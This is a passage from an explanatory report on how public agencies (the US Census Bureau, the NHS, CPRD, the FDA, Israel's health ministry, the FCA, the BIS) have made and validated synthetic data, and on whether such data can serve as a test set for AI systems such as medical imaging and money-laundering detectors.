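Steven Ruggles, who founded a large collection of census data at the University of Minnesota, was among the researchers who objected. They argued that synthetic data preserves a relationship only if its makers included it in their models, so researchers could not use it to discover anything unexpected. Reiter, who supports synthetic data, had already described this dependence on the models as a potentially serious limitation. More flexible generators can pick up some relationships that nobody specified, but they are not guaranteed to preserve all of them.

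The Bureau replied that researchers could develop their work on the synthetic file and have the final results validated. That is reasonable for a researcher who already has a hypothesis, but it doesn't help one who sees nothing interesting in the synthetic data and so never asks for validation.

The number of users was another difficulty. Vilhuber notes that the Minnesota collection alone lists nearly 5,000 publications from the previous five years that used the census, the American Community Survey or a similar survey. Staff had struggled to validate work for a few hundred registered users and could not have handled that many studies by hand.

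By the end of 2022 the Bureau had accepted that the methods were not ready for this survey, and it kept publishing files based on real answers, as the critics had wanted. The privacy problem that had led to the plan remained.

### Other countries' approaches

Germany also released synthetic business data in 2011, according to *Applying Data Synthesis for Longitudinal Business Data across Three Countries* (2020). But few countries have gone as far as the United States. Statistics New Zealand was a pioneer, yet Raab could find only one open synthetic file from the agency, with six variables from a discontinued income survey.

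The Bank of Portugal still runs a validation system. Researchers prepare their analyses with practice data on the bank's remote computers, and the bank runs the programs on confidential data. It has used containers for several years, mostly with economists, so Vilhuber's proposal is practical at least on that scale. But the bank hasn't approved the practice data for general release, so people can't download it.

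Statistics Canada and the Norwegian service Microdata.no let people analyse confidential data remotely without synthetic records. They protect the data by restricting the commands users can give. These limits may be acceptable for producing tables, but they would rule out most AI systems.

British bodies mostly favour low-fidelity files for practice, as ADR UK recommends. Raab found only a few British synthetic datasets that people can use outside a secure facility for anything beyond writing code. One teaching dataset imitates a survey of earnings linked to the 2011 census. Its makers started from published results and the distribution of each variable, and searched for artificial records that reproduced them. Students can therefore repeat the published analyses, but can't expect the data to be accurate for other analyses.

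American agencies are still working to combine synthetic data with validation. *Protecting Privacy and Expanding Access in a Modern Administrative Tax Data System* describes how the Urban Institute, a research organisation, has worked with the tax authorities on a synthetic file of income tax returns and an accompanying validation server.

### Validation for AI systems

Economists who use synthetic data want to learn something about the population, and validation gives them the answer from the real records. For AI developers, who want to know how well a system works, the equivalent check is to score the finished system on real records. Supporters of rehearsing on synthetic data already propose this.

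The agency that holds the records could instead take a firm's training program, train a new detector on some of the real records and score it on the rest. This is closer to what the Census Bureau does, because an economist's program recalculates everything from the confidential data. Jordon and colleagues also consider it an option to retrain a model completely on the real data. But the retrained detector's score doesn't apply to the product the firm already sells. The agency also couldn't safely hand the new detector back without further protection, since a model can memorise the records it was trained on.

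Reviewing the output should be easier than at the Census Bureau, because a score is much shorter than a set of regression tables. But even a score can reveal private information. For example, a developer who knows enough about one bank customer could write a detector that flags only that person. A precision of 100% would then show that the bank has labelled the customer a money launderer, and 0% would show that it hasn't.

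Reiter describes a similar attack on a verification server, which gives researchers only a score for how closely their results from the synthetic data agree with those from the confidential data. An attacker who wants to know someone's income requests the score for an analysis that includes that person, then calculates what the score would be for each possible income until one matches the server's score. Reiter suggests giving less precise scores or restricting what users can ask. A regulator could round its scores, refuse to score detectors that flag very few people and limit the number of submissions.

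Real records also give a less certain answer in an AI test than in most economic studies. An earnings record contains the figure the economist wants, barring errors, but a bank's labels miss any laundering the bank didn't catch. To look for missed cases, the agency could have experts examine a sample of the transactions flagged by the detector but not by the bank.

The Census Bureau could leave validation optional because researchers risk their reputations if they publish a false result. But a firm whose detector did unusually well on synthetic data has little reason to request a check that might lower its score. A public body should therefore require validation before a firm can advertise an official result, or at least publish unvalidated scores under a separate heading.

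A fast validation service would also reduce the need for realistic synthetic data. Vilhuber argues that if researchers could get validated results within hours, they would still use synthetic data that was less accurate. Similarly, a regulator with well-labelled real transactions might do better to publish a simple practice file and spend most of its money on quickly scoring AI systems on the real data. A regulator without such records can't offer validation, so its synthetic test would have to be accurate.

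## What health agencies learned from releasing synthetic patient data

Health agencies have released synthetic records for a wider range of purposes than census agencies have. Some files only help programmers learn a format, while others are meant for testing medical AI. Two of the most ambitious efforts come from regulators. The British regulator owns a dataset of half a million artificial patients, and scientists at the American regulator simulate X-rays of virtual breasts.

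### Files for learning the format

The National Health Service (NHS) in England holds more than 200 healthcare datasets. Applying to use one can take a long time, and applicants may not know which columns it contains until they get access. The *Artificial data pilot* from NHS Digital, now part of NHS England, therefore offers artificial versions of three sets of hospital records, each with up to a million rows.

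One program counts how often each value appears in each column of the real data, treating every column separately. It removes patient numbers and hides small counts. Officials check the counts under the usual rules for publishing statistics. After they approve, a second program, which has no access to the real records, fills each column at random from the counts. Simple rules then tidy the result, for example by swapping a patient's birth and death dates if the death date comes first.

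These rules don't restore the relationships between columns, so a record may show a five-year-old visiting the geriatrics department. NHS Digital warns that nobody can use the data for analysis, and that a statistical model built on it would not work on real patients. In a separate notice, it calls the data unsuitable for quality assurance or for testing developments in the hospital statistics, and says the synthetic totals differ from the real ones.

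The American agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for older people, released a free set of synthetic insurance claims called DE-SynPUF. It covers 2008 to 2010 and links each artificial patient's hospital, doctor and prescription claims, so developers can check that their software follows a patient from one file to another. The agency offers it for building software and training researchers, but warns that it has very limited value for drawing conclusions about real Medicare patients, because the method used to create it disturbed many of the relationships between variables. A high score on DE-SynPUF would therefore be weak evidence that a system can predict real patients' illnesses or costs.

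England's cancer registry has a more realistic free dataset, Health Data Insight's *Simulacrum*, whose makers tried to keep its statistical properties close to those of the real records. Researchers can write a query using the artificial data and, with permission, have it run on the real records. Public Health England's *NCRAS guide to using the Simulacrum and submitting code* warns that the more complex the query, the more approximate the result. This seriously limits its use for testing AI, since a system that predicts survival from twenty variables depends on much more complicated patterns than a table of cancers by age does.

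### Artificial patients for testing medical AI

The Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD) is a British research service that holds anonymised records from family doctors on over 60 million people. It is part of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices. CPRD offers four synthetic datasets. *Synthetic data for a health research programme* (Stickland and Almarzouq, 2024) classes two as high fidelity and two as medium fidelity.

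The medium-fidelity datasets reproduce the format of the real database and the links between its tables, but not the relationships among several variables. Most of the British bodies discussed earlier would probably call them low-fidelity. CPRD's *Release Notes* (2023) still list validating and testing analytics tools as uses of one of these datasets. It is reasonable to use it to check that a tool selects the right patients from the tables, but not to judge the tool's medical predictions.

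One of the high-fidelity datasets covers risk factors for heart disease and stroke and contains 499,344 artificial patients, according to HDR UK's catalogue entry, *CPRD Cardiovascular Disease Synthetic Dataset* (2020). The other covers Covid-19, and HDR UK lists 4,173,000 patients in it. In MHRA's *New synthetic datasets to assist COVID-19 and cardiovascular research*, CPRD's director, Janet Valentine, presented them as a way for researchers and companies to validate new AI and medical devices. CPRD goes further in its own announcement, claiming that they can replace real patient data in machine-learning research, but the catalogue describes the cardiovascular dataset as a proof of concept. According to the catalogue, that dataset also doesn't have the structure of the source database, so a product that runs on it may still fail to load real CPRD files.

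Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating high-fidelity synthetic patient data for assessing machine learning healthcare software*, describe the method. They used 23 variables from the records of 122,328 patients and fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect variables that depend on each other. The variables with arrows pointing to x are called its parents. The network gives the probability of a whole patient record as:

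p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Suppose an arrow runs from age to type 2 diabetes, and that 3% of 40-year-olds and 15% of 70-year-olds have the disease. The generator first draws an age. If it draws 70, it assigns the patient diabetes with 15% probability, then draws any variables that depend on diabetes.

An advantage of this method is that doctors can inspect the arrows. Most of the arrows Tucker and colleagues found showed familiar links, such as the one between smoking and severe mental illness. However, the network had no clear link between patients' blood pressure and whether they were taking medicine for it. Anyone who saw the diagram would know not to use the data to test software that relies on this link. The gap would be much harder to notice with CTGAN or another neural network.

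Family doctors' records also have many gaps. The ratio used to assess cholesterol was missing for about 88% of patients. Deleting everyone with missing values changed the age distribution considerably, so the researchers tried to reproduce the gaps. One version treated "missing" as another possible value. A second version added hidden variables, which made some distributions more realistic but produced far fewer gaps than the real data has. Testing on data from the second version could make software that handles incomplete records badly seem better than it is.

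Combinations of variables were harder to reproduce than single variables. The researchers repeatedly used a statistical test to compare 1,000 real records with 1,000 synthetic ones. On average, the test found no significant difference for 75% of pairs of variables, 67% of groups of three and 59% of groups of four, but a prediction model may combine all 23 variables.

Tucker and colleagues then compared how well prediction models did on real and synthetic records. For a model predicting stroke and heart attack, the curves showing the balance between missed cases and false alarms had similar shapes on both. This is encouraging, but the statistic they used, Granger causality, measures whether one curve helps to predict another, not whether the two are equal. One type of curve they compared always rises from 0 to 1, so even quite different models might pass the test. They also appear to have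 trained separate models on the real and synthetic data, rather than comparing one finished product's scores on both.

The more recent *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort* reports that a model trained on synthetic patients to predict kidney disease scored 0.70 on real ones, compared with 0.73 for a model trained on real patients. Guessing would score 0.5. This is another "train on synthetic, test on real" check, so it supports using synthetic data to train models but not to test them.

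### Access and price

CPRD restricts who can download the high-fidelity datasets. Tucker and colleagues found that a few synthetic records were identical or very similar to those of real patients, and recommended simulating privacy attacks before any release without access controls. Myles, who directs CPRD, argues in *High-fidelity synthetic patient data applications and privacy considerations* that the privacy concerns are manageable if the supplier protects patients' privacy when generating the data and then assesses the risk that someone could identify them.

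HDR UK's catalogue lists a waiting time of one to two months for either dataset. Users may not link the data to other records, and they face restrictions on the project, the institution and the length of use. The catalogue also limits the data to research use, so a company would have to ask whether research use includes testing a product for sale.

The price is harder to establish. Stickland and Almarzouq reported in January 2024 that the real datasets cost 10 or 100 times as much as the synthetic ones, depending on the licence, and that CPRD charges only enough to recover its costs. The University of East Anglia agreed to pay £99,000 for a one-year licence to the real data, according to a 2025 notice on the government website Find a Tender. If the same ratios applied to that contract, synthetic data would cost about £1,000 or £10,000. The *Inventory of synthetic datasets* on GitHub mentions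 a fee for all four synthetic datasets, but a research project's notes on Ecosyste.ms describe two as free under a data-sharing agreement. Those two are probably the medium-fidelity datasets, which the project was using.

Even at £10,000, a small firm would pay much less for the synthetic data than for the real records. But nobody has shown that test scores on the synthetic data match those on real patients. Raab notes that the websites for both the CPRD data and the Simulacrum warn extensively that results may differ from those on the real data.

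### Simulated mammograms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has taken a different approach to testing AI that looks for breast cancer. In Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography*, FDA scientists present M-SYNTH, a free collection of about 45,000 simulated mammograms. They made it in four steps:

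1. A program builds a random three-dimensional breast, with a chosen proportion of glandular tissue to fat. There are 1,200 of these digital breasts, 300 at each of four levels of density.
2. Engineering software squashes the breast to between 3.5 and 6 centimetres thick, as a mammography machine would.
3. In half of the cases, the program inserts a spiky mass at a place where the milk-producing tissue makes a tumour plausible.
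4. Another program follows individual X-ray photons through the tissue to a detector modelled on a Siemens machine, then adds electronic noise. The result is an ordinary-looking mammogram.

The team trained neural networks to detect whether an image contained a mass, and tested them on other simulated images. The table shows how each property affected detection.

| Property | Values tested | Effect on detection |
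|---|---|---|
| Breast density | Fatty, scattered, heterogeneously dense, dense | Usually best in fatty breasts and worst in dense ones |
| Radius of the mass | 5, 7 and 9 mm | Larger masses were easier to find |
| Density of the mass | 1, 1.06 and 1.1 times that of glandular tissue | Denser masses were easier to find |
| Radiation dose | 20% to 100% of the recommended dose | Little effect in the detailed results |

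The paper is inconsistent about the effect of dose, because its summary reports that performance drops at lower doses. The other trends are what doctors would expect, since dense tissue can hide a tumour.

This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison with real images. The team trained a network on 410 real mammograms and tested it on the simulated ones. Its scores were lower but showed similar trends, which means it had learned something from real patients that also worked on M-SYNTH. But the test images were simulated, so the experiment can't show that the same changes in breast or mass would affect the network's score on real women's images by the same amount.

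An earlier simulation made with the same tools used about 3,000 digital patients to compare ordinary mammography with tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles to build a nearly three-dimensional image. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (2024) reports that the simulation replicated the result of a clinical study with hundreds of women. This supports using simulation to compare imaging methods, though two AI products may differ in ways that the simulator doesn't capture.

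### The value of knowing where the lesion is

With real mammograms, testers often know that a woman had cancer but not exactly where the edges of the tumour were. Specialists can draw the edges afterwards, but this is slow, costly and prone to error. In a simulation, the program that inserts the tumour also records its position.

If a dataset records where each tumour is, a tester can tell whether a detector found the tumour or was right by luck. When a detector marks harmless tissue in an image with a tumour elsewhere, a test that only checks for "cancer or no cancer" counts this as a success. *T-SYNTH* (Wiedeman, Sarmakeeva and colleagues, 2025), a successor to M-SYNTH, required the detector to draw a box around each suspected lesion and gave credit only if the centre of the box was close enough to the centre of the true one. It also counted wrong boxes per image, because each one makes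 work for a radiologist. The paper reports that boxes in its real dataset sometimes enclosed several lesions and might not be consistently drawn.

The known positions also include those of masses that a radiologist would miss, so finding one counts as a correct detection, as does finding a planted money-laundering case.

A simulator also lets testers change one thing at a time. They can image the same simulated breast with a 5 mm mass and then a 7 mm one, or at several radiation doses. Exposing a woman to repeated X-rays just to test software would be unethical. The simulator can supply as many unusual cases as testers want. Wiedeman and colleagues' test set of real images had only 31 images of dense breasts with lesions, compared with 150 in their simulated set.

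The simulated images still look different from real ones. Much of the difference comes from manufacturers' secret image-processing software, which affects sharpness and contrast. A product tuned to one manufacturer's images could do badly on T-SYNTH but well in a hospital. M-SYNTH and T-SYNTH also contain masses but not calcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer, so a detector that is excellent at finding masses would score highly even if it couldn't find calcifications.

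Wiedeman and colleagues also compared T-SYNTH with an AI image generator that they had adapted using only 16 real lesions. Detectors trained partly on the generator's images did better on real patients than those trained with T-SYNTH, probably because the generator's lesions looked more like those in the test set. This doesn't make the generator a better source of tests, because it learns only what is visible in its source images and can't supply the true anatomy behind them. A supplier could use a simulator to measure how detection changes with the size of a mass, and real images to measure overall performance.

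### Israel's birth registry

In February 2024 Israel's health ministry released individual records of births in 2014 with a formal privacy guarantee. Hod and Canetti (2024), in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, describe how they designed the release with people inside and outside the ministry. They believe it was the first of its kind in the world.

The designers turned what these people wanted from the file into several numerical criteria that the data had to satisfy. A differentially private generator works partly by chance, so it may produce a dataset that fails them. The designers could keep generating datasets until one passed, but each attempt uses some of the privacy budget, and so does comparing the result with the real records.

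Hod and Canetti used private selection, a method developed by Kunal Talwar and Jingcheng Liu. The program makes a random number of attempts, scores each one in a way that also protects privacy, and releases a good one without revealing the rest. The total privacy loss is only a small multiple of the loss from one attempt, however many the program makes. The designers combined their criteria into a single selection to avoid a separate privacy loss for each criterion.

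The total privacy budget was ε = 9.98, which is a weak guarantee on its own. But the guarantee has no extra allowance for failure, and it covers both the mother and the newborn described in each record. The ministry evidently preferred a usable file to a much stricter limit.

The registry also limited the release to a single year of births. Kulynych and colleagues cite it as an example of sharing data for a narrow purpose, where the owner knows in advance what users will calculate.

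A supplier of AI tests could likewise set criteria beforehand. For example, it could reject any dataset on which several known diagnostic systems rank in a different order than on real patients, although checking this would use some of the privacy budget.

### Synthetic evidence in device approval

Regulators are mostly interested in synthetic data for uses other than a common AI test. Duke University (2025) reports that the European Medicines Agency wants to use it to help make health data easier to exchange, and that CPRD is trying to validate it for enlarging small samples and for external control arms. An external control arm is a comparison group from outside a clinical trial, used when too few patients are available to receive the standard treatment.

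The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommends testing on data that is independent of the training data and represents the device's intended patients. A company could easily meet the first condition with simulated mammograms made by somebody else. The second is much harder, because the company would have to show that the simulated women resemble real ones in whatever ways affect its detector. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* argues that synthetic test data must meet stricter requirements than synthetic training data.

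The FDA has more established rules for computer simulations based on physics, such as a model of how an implant bends. Under its 2023 guidance, how much evidence a company needs of a model's accuracy depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a mistake could do. By that standard, simulated mammograms would need only modest evidence of accuracy if real images provided the main result and the simulations were used to check that a cancer detector doesn't get much worse in dense breasts, but very strong evidence if the company used them alone to show that the detector finds cancer.

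The FDA scientists who made M-SYNTH call their work a proof of concept and a complement to other evaluation, and they don't propose the second use. They warn that results on simulated images may not fully indicate real-world performance or even real-world trends, though they expect simulation to become practical for regulatory evaluation as it improves. For now, a good score on M-SYNTH is useful supporting evidence, but a company should still expect to test its product on images from real patients.

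## What financial regulators learned from synthetic transaction data

The FCA has worked on synthetic financial data since 2020, and in 2026 it gave firms artificial bank transactions for testing money-laundering detectors. This is probably the closest any public body has come to supplying a common synthetic test. The FCA has been open about the data's flaws but has published very few numbers.

### From the DataSprint to a permanent sandbox

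In July and August 2020 the FCA brought together 120 people from financial firms, start-ups, universities and elsewhere to make synthetic financial data. According to the FCA's *Digital sandbox pilot*, this three-week DataSprint produced reference data on millions of artificial people and businesses. One firm that took part, FinCrime Dynamics, says the banking data contained more than 400 million records. The participants were volunteers, and more than 50 kept improving the data after the event.

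The data was for the Digital Sandbox, where firms could build prototypes without access to real customers' records. The first pilot ran from October 2020 to February 2021. It covered fraud, the finances of vulnerable customers and lending to small businesses, all problems the pandemic had made more urgent. The FCA received 94 applications, according to Markets Media, and accepted 28, of which 12 dealt with financial crime.

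Most participants developed their products faster as a result. This benefit is weak evidence that the data could serve as a test, because a firm can build a prototype quickly on unrealistic data.

FinCrime Dynamics helped to make the data and then took part in the pilot. This did no harm when everyone was building prototypes, but in a competitive test it would have given the company an unfair advantage. A regulator can't easily avoid this problem, because the people who know most about detecting financial crime often work for companies that sell detection systems.

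A second pilot, on sustainable finance, ran from October 2021 to March 2022, according to the OECD. In its report on the pilot, *Supporting innovation in ESG data and disclosures* (2022), the FCA acknowledged that the quality of the synthetic data sometimes suffered. The FCA made the sandbox permanent in August 2023.

### The expert group's advice

In 2023 the FCA also set up a Synthetic Data Expert Group of 21 people from industry, universities and public bodies. The group's first report, *Using Synthetic Data in Financial Services* (2024), covered system testing and model validation, among other themes. The group's second and last report, *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (2025), is about governance. It isn't official guidance, although 31% of respondents to a 2022 FCA consultation had said the regulator should produce guidelines, standards or governance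 frameworks.

Most of the advice is for firms that make synthetic data for their own models, but much of it also applies to a shared test. The group recommends judging data by its intended use. It expects fraud detection to require data with accurate rare events and complex correlations, while data for internal software tests can be less precise. Comparing distributions and correlations with those of the real data is an easy way to find crude mistakes, such as a column on the wrong scale, but it can miss more complicated patterns, particularly in transaction data.

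The group therefore prefers checks that use a model. One is "train on synthetic, test on real", which can't show that the synthetic records would make a good test. In a more relevant check, a firm trains and tests a model on synthetic data, then compares its accuracy, precision and recall with the results on real data. A large gap suggests that the synthetic data lacks some types of case or oversimplifies how the variables interact.

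Similar or better scores can be misleading. If the synthetic data contains near-copies of real records, a model may have memorised the answers before it is tested. The model may also have overfitted, meaning it has learned quirks of one dataset that don't occur elsewhere. The FCA's Synthetic Data Expert Group advises firms to investigate any improvement they can't explain.

The group found no single privacy measure that works for every dataset. It suggests combining several measures with simulated attacks, including membership inference, and possibly bringing in independent experts. It also wants firms to record how they balanced privacy against fidelity, and why.

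Specialists from the FCA, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute came to a similar view at a roundtable. *Exploring Synthetic Data Validation*, by Marshall, Markham and colleagues, reports that the difficulty of checking synthetic data remains a critical barrier to its use, and that the requirements depend on the task.

### How the FCA made its money-laundering data

The FCA's largest project of this kind began in autumn 2024, according to A-Team Insight. Its partners were the Alan Turing Institute, the financial-crime consultancy Plenitude, and Napier AI, which sells software for detecting money laundering. They started from real records of UK retail banking, and Gosland and colleagues describe three steps:

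1. The FCA obtained bank data that the supplier had already anonymised. The FCA had not asked for any personal details.
2. Experts in financial crime added artificial examples of money laundering.
3. The team used AIM, the differentially private method that builds data from noisy tables of counts, to generate a new dataset from the combined records.

The experts chose money-laundering patterns that a bank's compliance staff would recognise. These included payments split to stay below a reporting threshold, money moved quickly through several accounts to hide its origin, and money sent through intermediaries back to the account where it started. The team varied these patterns so that a detector couldn't find every case with one fixed rule, and made some variations harder to detect.

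Location was a particular privacy problem because a full postcode can narrow a customer's location down to a handful of homes. The team kept only the first part of the postcode, which covers a whole district. This protects customers, but the data can no longer be used to identify several supposedly unrelated account holders who live in the same street.

It isn't clear when the team added the criminals to the final data. In the three steps, the team added them before running AIM. But in discussing AIM's limitations, Gosland and colleagues say the team selected accounts from the generated data and built the typologies around them. The team may have added criminals at both stages.

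Whether the criminals were added before or after AIM was run matters for a test. If they were added before, AIM would have broken up their sequences of payments along with everyone else's, and it might be unclear which of the resulting records should count as criminal. If they were added afterwards, the sequences and labels would be intact, but the criminal payments would come from a different process than the ordinary ones, and a detector might recognise that difference instead of the crime.

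### What the FCA checked

The team compared statistics for the synthetic data with those for the anonymised source data and found little divergence. Gosland and colleagues conclude that the synthetic data is "a reliable substitute for its real-world counterpart". That conclusion is too strong, since the FCA's own expert group had warned that such comparisons can miss important patterns in transactions. Gosland and colleagues later warn that firms may rely too much on synthetic data if they see it as a substitute for live data. This warning is hard to reconcile with their conclusion and has better evidence behind it.

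Gosland and colleagues report that the privacy protection was sufficient and that the project fully managed the remaining risks. They don't describe any simulated attacks.

The team also ran standard industry methods on the data to see whether they could find the planted cases. Some cases were easy to find and others were hard, as the FCA wanted. If every detector found every case, or none, nobody could use the data to tell good detectors from bad ones. This spread of difficulty doesn't show that the data is realistic, because the makers of a test can adjust the difficulty until average detectors catch half the cases, whatever share they would catch at a bank.

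The project's second step produced real bank records with planted, labelled crimes. The team could have done a stronger check by running several finished detectors on both these records and the AIM data, then comparing the scores and rankings. This would have shown how much AIM changed the results, though not whether the planted crimes resembled real ones. Gosland and colleagues report no such comparison.

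### The faults in the data

Because AIM generated each transaction independently, it lost customers' routines. A real customer might receive a salary on the 28th and pay rent on the 1st of every month. The synthetic data can have the right number of salaries and rent payments overall while no customer follows that kind of pattern. Many detectors look for departures from a customer's usual behaviour, but customers in this data may have few regular habits.

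The missing sequences could also make some detectors seem more accurate than they are. If the planted criminals are almost the only customers whose payments follow logically from one another, a detector could catch them by flagging any orderly series of payments. At a real bank, the same detector would also flag ordinary customers who receive a salary and pay a mortgage. The team tried to fit the typologies into the data as naturally as possible, but its report doesn't show how well this worked.

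The team generated customers, accounts and transactions as linked tables, because laundering often shows up only in the connections between them. Some of the links came out wrong. Some customers have unusually many accounts, branch identifiers are inconsistent, and there are currency anomalies. A detector might reasonably flag a customer with many accounts as suspicious, but it could score lower for doing so on this dataset because the extra accounts may be a generation error.

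The FCA documented some anomalies instead of correcting them, because it reasoned that real bank data is messy and a cleaner dataset would be less useful for testing. That is sensible for errors that came from the bank, but weaker as a defence of errors the generator introduced, since those won't ever appear in real data.

The team couldn't always tell whether an odd pattern came from the planted crimes, the privacy protection or an interaction between the two. An odd pattern in a bank's records has some cause in the world, such as a crime or a new type of account, and an investigator can look into it. If the generator caused the pattern, there is nothing to find, and a detector that learns it has learned something false. Gosland and colleagues' claim that the ambiguity reflects the complexity of real financial data is therefore unconvincing.

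Finally, like any test with planted cases, the data covers only crimes that experts already know about. The source data may also include undetected laundering. Any trace of it that survived AIM would carry the label "ordinary", so a detector that flagged it would be marked wrong.

### The regulator's warnings

Gosland and colleagues warn that firms could tune their products to the typologies in the dataset without getting better at detecting laundering in general. Suppose a firm learns that the planted criminals usually send money through three intermediaries. It could write a rule for chains of three, score well, and miss a criminal who uses five. This could happen even to an honest firm that keeps whichever changes raise its score.

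They also warn of false assurance, in which a firm mistakes quirks of the generator for signs of crime and overestimates how well its product works. Even a dataset without quirks would go out of date, because criminals change their methods in response to new technology and enforcement. Unless somebody refreshes the data, firms may prepare for "yesterday's risks rather than tomorrow's". The FCA concludes that synthetic data should complement live data, and that banks still need to calibrate and check their systems on real customers. The law firm TLT gave its readers the same message.

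However, the FCA also hopes that the data will give firms a credible, regulator-supported way to show that their products work. These two aims conflict. A small vendor will want to tell banks that its product caught 90% of the criminals in the regulator's data, and a bank may not read the limitations. A misleading score can do more damage when the FCA's name makes banks more likely to trust it.

Vendors already cite results on synthetic data in sales material. Napier AI tested detection models on large synthetic datasets in the Supercharged Sandbox, a different FCA programme. FF News published the company's claim that the models detect money laundering more effectively than traditional rules and use much less computing power. Napier AI now includes the models in its commercial software. They may well be better, but a bank would need results on its own transactions to know.

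### What the FCA has not published

The public report gives no ε and very few other figures. The gaps limit what an outsider can check:

| Missing from the report | What a reader can't check |
|---|---|
| The value of ε | How strong the privacy guarantee is, and how badly the noise distorted rare cases |
| Whether ε covers a customer or a single payment | Whether someone with hundreds of payments has much protection |
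| Which statistics the team compared, and the results | Whether relationships between variables survived, or only the distribution of each one |
| The share of transactions that are criminal | What a detector's precision on the data would mean at a bank |
| The detection methods the team tried, and their scores | Whether a new product does better than existing ones |

The missing ε makes it hard to assess the claim that privacy protection was sufficient. The FCA could have used the same description for a dataset made at ε = 1, which would have a meaningful guarantee, and one made at ε = 10, which would have almost none. The anonymised source and restricted access add protection, but an outsider can't tell how much privacy depends on them.

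The share of criminal transactions matters just as much when interpreting a score. Suppose a detector catches 80% of criminal transactions and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. About 81% of its alerts will be right if one transaction in 20 is criminal, but only about 7% will be right if one in 1,000 is. The detector is equally good in both cases, but in the second a bank would have to investigate more than 13 alerts for each criminal transaction it found, instead of one or two.

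One reason to withhold some of this is that precise details of the planted crimes would help firms tune their products to them. But publishing ε doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, and publishing the overall share of crime would reveal little. The FCA may have given participants fuller documentation, and it says disclosure of the data's limitations should develop if it widens access.

### The 2026 sprint

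The FCA supplied the data to firms taking part in its Synthetic Data AML Solution Sprint, which ran from 13 May to 8 July 2026. Firms developing systems to monitor transactions could apply until 26 April, and the FCA was particularly interested in new techniques such as AI. Participants could use the data only during the sprint and only through the Digital Sandbox, under a contract and strict controls.

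The eight weeks consisted of a short training course, a development period and a final event where teams shared their findings. According to the FCA's *TechSprints*, the teams would test their detectors and assess how well the data supported the work. The assessment could be more valuable than the tests, because professional money-laundering investigators are well placed to judge whether the planted cases look like cases they have seen. The FCA planned to use their feedback to improve later versions of the data.

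No results appear to have been published as of early December 2026. The FCA has not released scores, an evaluation of the data or a list of participants. Nobody outside the sprint can therefore say whether the detectors ranked in a believable order, whether firms found the faults a serious obstacle, or whether any product that did well later worked at a bank. The FCA may still publish an evaluation, as it did after the first sandbox pilot.

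Even if the sprint had produced results, it would not have been a benchmark, because the FCA had not settled how to score the detectors. Gosland and colleagues list common metrics and validation methods among the questions for the future. These would let people compare and trust results from different firms. If one firm reports the share of criminal accounts it caught and another reports the share of criminal payments, nobody can tell which did better.

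The FCA is also considering wider access, with options including licences, usage agreements and making the data part of regulatory testing. The last would be a large change from the current arrangement, in which firms experiment for eight weeks and nothing depends on the outcome.

### Quantum computing trials in 2027

The FCA has announced another use for synthetic data. In November 2026 it invited financial firms, quantum computing companies and national laboratories to join a Quantum Experimentation Group (Brearley, 2026, *FCA launches quantum computing initiative to combat financial crime*). The group will start in the first quarter of 2027 and look at whether machine learning on quantum computers could help detect money laundering and fraud. Organisations can register interest until 31 December 2026.

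The FCA will supply a synthetic dataset, and participants will compare their quantum methods with ordinary computing, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Plans 2027 Quantum Experiments on Financial Crime* (2026). Because participants will all work on the same question, this is closer to a common test than to a sprint in which each firm demonstrates its own product. The FCA has also said that taking part doesn't mean it approves or endorses a firm or its technology, which should discourage some of the marketing that such a test would attract.

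It isn't clear whether the group will use the 2026 money-laundering data. If it does, the comparison could be unfair to the quantum methods, because AIM might not have preserved the complicated patterns they may be better at finding. In that case, a finding that they did no better than an ordinary computer would be partly due to AIM.

### Project Aurora

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, used synthetic payments in Project Aurora to test whether authorities would catch more money laundering if they analysed payments from many banks together. Criminals often move money through several banks and countries, so each bank sees only a small part of the scheme.

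The BIS compared the usual arrangement, in which each bank monitors its own customers, with monitoring across a whole country and across borders. It reported in 2023 that the combined approach detected up to three times as many complex money laundering schemes and reduced false alarms by up to 80%.

Synthetic data suited this question well, because no authority could easily have pooled real customers' payments from several countries just to see whether pooling was worthwhile. The direction of the result is believable, since someone who can see the whole chain of payments has more evidence. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because it depends on how many of the planted schemes crossed between banks, which the modellers had to decide. The improvement is also reported as "up to" a figure, so it reflects the best results rather than typical ones.

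Aurora therefore resembles the simulated comparison of mammography and tomosynthesis. In both, researchers used artificial cases to compare two broad, obviously different approaches. Ranking ten similar detectors is harder, because the differences between them may be smaller than the errors in the data.

### SynthAML

SynthAML is smaller than the FCA's programme but provides more direct evidence on whether scores on synthetic data carry over to real data. *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods* (Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2023) describes the public dataset, which is based on Spar Nord's records and groups 16 million transactions into 20,000 alerts.

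An alert is a case that the bank's monitoring system has flagged as suspicious. Staff investigate it and either report it to the authorities or dismiss it. A model tested on SynthAML has to predict which they did. Such predictions are useful to banks because most alerts at a typical bank are false alarms, and investigating them is expensive.

The researchers compared results on the synthetic data with results on the bank's real data, and concluded that performance on SynthAML can carry over to the real world. This is encouraging for a public test, especially because they used realistic bank data rather than a simulation built only from rules. The FCA has published no equivalent comparison.

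But SynthAML is based on one bank's data, and the real data in the comparison came from the same bank. A detector could do well on both and still perform poorly at a British bank with different customers and rules for raising alerts. The task is also narrower than the FCA's. SynthAML starts from cases that a monitoring system has flagged, so it can't be used to test whether a new detector would find the criminals that the system missed. Its labels record what the bank's staff decided to report, not who was guilty, so a model can score highly by agreeing with the investigators even when they are wrong.

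A regulator could extend this approach by asking several banks to run the same detectors on their own alerts and on the synthetic ones. The banks would only have to share the scores, not customer records. If the real and synthetic alerts ranked the detectors similarly at most of the banks, a small firm with no access to real data could show banks its synthetic score as evidence of how its detector would compare with others on real alerts.

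## What happens to test data after publication

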